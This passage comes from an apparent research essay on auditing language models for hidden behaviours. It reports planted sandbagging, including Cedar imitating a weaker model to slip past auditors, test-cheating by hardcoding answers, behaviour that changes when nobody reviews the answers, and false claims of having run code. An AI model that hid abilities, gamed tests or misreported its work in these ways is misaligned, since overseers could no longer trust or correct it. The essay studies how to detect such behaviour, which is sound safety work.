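In text completion, the model continues raw text with no chat formatting. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. In scaffolding, a second language model writes up to 100 varied inputs at once.

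The averages combine very different results across models. Scaffolded text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents, probably because these models readily produce more text like those documents. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest targets, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

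Sparse autoencoders and a tool called the logit lens provided little benefit on any type of model, though the autoencoders helped in some cases. On models sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, but several other tools reached 14 or 15. The autoencoder tool showed the agent only features, not the reconstruction error, so its weak result is not evidence about whether that error contains hidden abilities.

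### A tool that selected by residual

The logit lens result is more relevant because the tool used a residual to choose what to show the agent. A logit lens applies a model's output layer to the activations of an earlier layer, here layer 50. This gives a rough prediction of the next token before the later layers have run. Let S(x) be that rough prediction, M(x) the model's final prediction, and D the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The tool ran the model on 50 generic prompts, kept the positions where D was above 12, and showed the agent the layer 50 predictions at those positions.

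This threshold is demanding. If D is measured in natural logarithms from the final prediction, and the model ends up almost certain of one token, the earlier guess must have given that token a probability below e⁻¹², or about 6 in a million. The hope is that an idea that later layers suppress will still be visible at layer 50. For example, the earlier guess might be "Russia" where the model goes on to write something neutral.

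The result shows that a list of these positions did not help this agent much. It is weak evidence against the hypothesis that residuals concentrate where unexplained cognition is, because the agent never received a list of low-divergence or random positions for comparison. There are also several reasons why this particular residual might be uninformative:

- The output layer is designed to read the final layer's activations. It may decode layer 50 badly, in which case many large divergences are failures of the surrogate.
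- A planted behaviour that is already visible at layer 50 and stays in the final prediction leaves a small divergence, so the filter removes it.
- Generic prompts may not trigger a behaviour that depends on context.
- Most of the planted behaviours are dispositions. A model that flatters its users doesn't need any ability that ordinary Llama lacks.

A smaller experiment gives slight evidence to the contrary. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the threshold by trying every whole number from 1 to 15 on 12 of the models. A language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether the remaining guesses would point an auditor towards it. A threshold of 12 gave the best results, so positions with a large divergence were apparently more informative than those with a small one. However, the test used one fixed prompt, and they picked the threshold on the same models they used to measure its benefit.

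### Why good evidence may not help

Some tools revealed evidence of a planted behaviour when researchers tested the tools in isolation, but did not help the agent find the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Agents did not use plain text completion, a useful tool, in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Scaffolding helps because a single call produces many varied outputs.

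Tools can also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, and the agent then wasted time on it. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to test ideas taken from Petri.

The hardest step is getting from evidence to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder provided a good clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

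All three problems would affect an auditor with a list of large residuals. The list might contain the right inputs among hundreds of surrogate failures, and the auditor would still have to work out what the right inputs had in common. In the Moral Machine study, people did this by hand, using a simple model in which they could read every term.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the sparse autoencoder's list of features with ordinary text. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and writes a description z. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to rebuild the activation. The error is

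‖*h* − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make this error small. The finished autoencoders explained between 60% and 80% of the variance in activations, so 20% to 40% remained in the residual.

The same error provides a rough check on individual claims. A researcher deletes one claim from z and measures how much the error grows. Suppose the error is 0.30 with the full description, 0.34 without the claim that the text is about Korean history, and 0.30 without the claim that it names a particular king. The activation probably contains something about Korean history, but the claim about the king may be made up. On average, deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The descriptions also contained many false details. The researchers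 therefore trust broad themes more than details, especially themes that recur across neighbouring tokens.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) summarises a test of the method on a version of the hidden-objective game. Earlier successes had relied heavily on the training data, so some of the agents had no access to it. These agents found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time with the method and less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

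This is progress on a hard version of the task, but the success rate is still low. The results also depended on the layer, since the output of autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. The verbalizer started as a copy of the target model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think training brought this knowledge out. If so, the method works partly by eliciting what the model knows, as well as by reading its activations.

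As with sparse autoencoders, the agents read the explanation, not the residual. The researchers speculate that some information in activations can't be put into words. If so, that information would be in the 20% to 40% that the descriptions leave out, and nobody has yet looked there for a planted behaviour.

### The sandbagging game

In the games described so far, the auditors were looking for a disposition, but in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team hid abilities instead. The red team prepared five models and password-locked two of them to underperform on certain tests. The other three were benign, though two of them had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. The blue team could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model that they knew to be benign.

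The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. They then had another 80, during which they could also train the models. These were their stated probabilities that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it was | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitated Llama 3.1 8B on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
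| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

They classified one model in five correctly in the first phase and two in the second. (The probabilities may be exaggerated, because winning required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a benign model.)

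Cedar and Yew show that comparison with a weaker model can mislead auditors. Yew was the weaker model, so it had no residual, but the auditors suspected it because they expected a larger model to do better. Cedar was a 70-billion-parameter model that had learned to match the weaker model's probabilities, so it also had little residual. The auditors judged it the only model safe to deploy.

The best clue in the first phase came from linear probes trained to detect deception, which gave Cedar high scores on many tasks. These scores didn't match Cedar's behaviour, but they were correct. However, the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on the scores.

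Auditors do much better when a model doesn't conceal its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two benign models.

### A residual in how models learn

Training access allowed the blue team to catch Cedar because a model that already has an ability can regain it quickly. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turn this into a comparison between models. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but update only a fraction p of the trainable parameters. If e(p) is how strongly the model then shows the behaviour, the score is

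e(p) / e(1)

A high score means that a small update worked nearly as well as a full one, which suggests that the model already had most of the behaviour. The residual is the difference between this score and the score of a control, which can be another model or an unrelated behaviour.

Five of the researchers' own models had behaviours that appeared only when the prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish these models from controls without the behaviours, but limited fine-tuning distinguished all five. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B, the model they were built on, using examples merely related to the planted behaviour. The AuditBench result is weaker because the researchers had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly, and because any fine-tuned model might learn a little differently from its original.

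The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, the score was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

This is the clearest success for a residual in these studies. But the auditor has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it, and the right fraction of parameters varies. With too few, the model learns nothing, and with too many, the controls do about as well. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The method also requires training access, which outside testers don't always have, as the AI Security Institute points out.

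### From a residual to a finding

Before treating a suspicious residual as a finding, an auditor should reproduce it, intervene on the suspected cause and, if the claim is about a hidden ability, get the model to use that ability.

In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model search 11,060 audit transcripts for odd behaviour that they had *not* planted. This was an informal residual, since the surrogate was their own description of each model. The findings needed replication, because most of the oddities appeared in less than 1% of about 17,000 new samples and may have been flukes. One was reproducible. Some models finished their answer and then wrote the user's reply as well, and nearly all of these models had received the stronger training against confessing. The cause was a bug in that training data rather than a hidden competence. About 11% of the examples had a user's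 message where the model's answer should have been. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst one fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

Correcting the data intervened on the cause, and auditors can also intervene on activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number after a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did, which is good evidence that the model was using the information about the reward. However, the original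 behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and apparently did not reproduce through the public version of the model, so auditors need to check that a behaviour reproduces as well as intervene on activations.

Elicitation needs controls as well. In the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct solution recovered the hidden performance of both sandbaggers. Oak gained about 35 percentage points on the hacking puzzles, though the blue team ran out of time before trying this. But Baobab, which was hiding nothing, also gained 10 points on difficult science questions. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses, where the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the example. A gain is evidence of a hidden ability only if it exceeds the gain in comparable benign models and holds on tasks that the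 model can't solve by copying.

None of these audits, and perhaps no published audit, has ranked inputs by a surrogate's error and then tested whether the model had unexpected abilities on the highest-ranked ones. Such a test is possible because the AuditBench and sandbagging models are public and their hidden behaviours are known. The sandbagging models are the better choice because they hide an ability. An auditor could fit a surrogate to Cedar or Oak without the password, take the 200 inputs with the largest residuals and 200 at random, and train a separate copy of the model on a few correct solutions from each set. If residuals are a useful guide, the copy trained on the high-residual set should recover more of the hidden performance on new tasks. Cedar would be the harder test because the red team trained it to leave as small a residual as possible.
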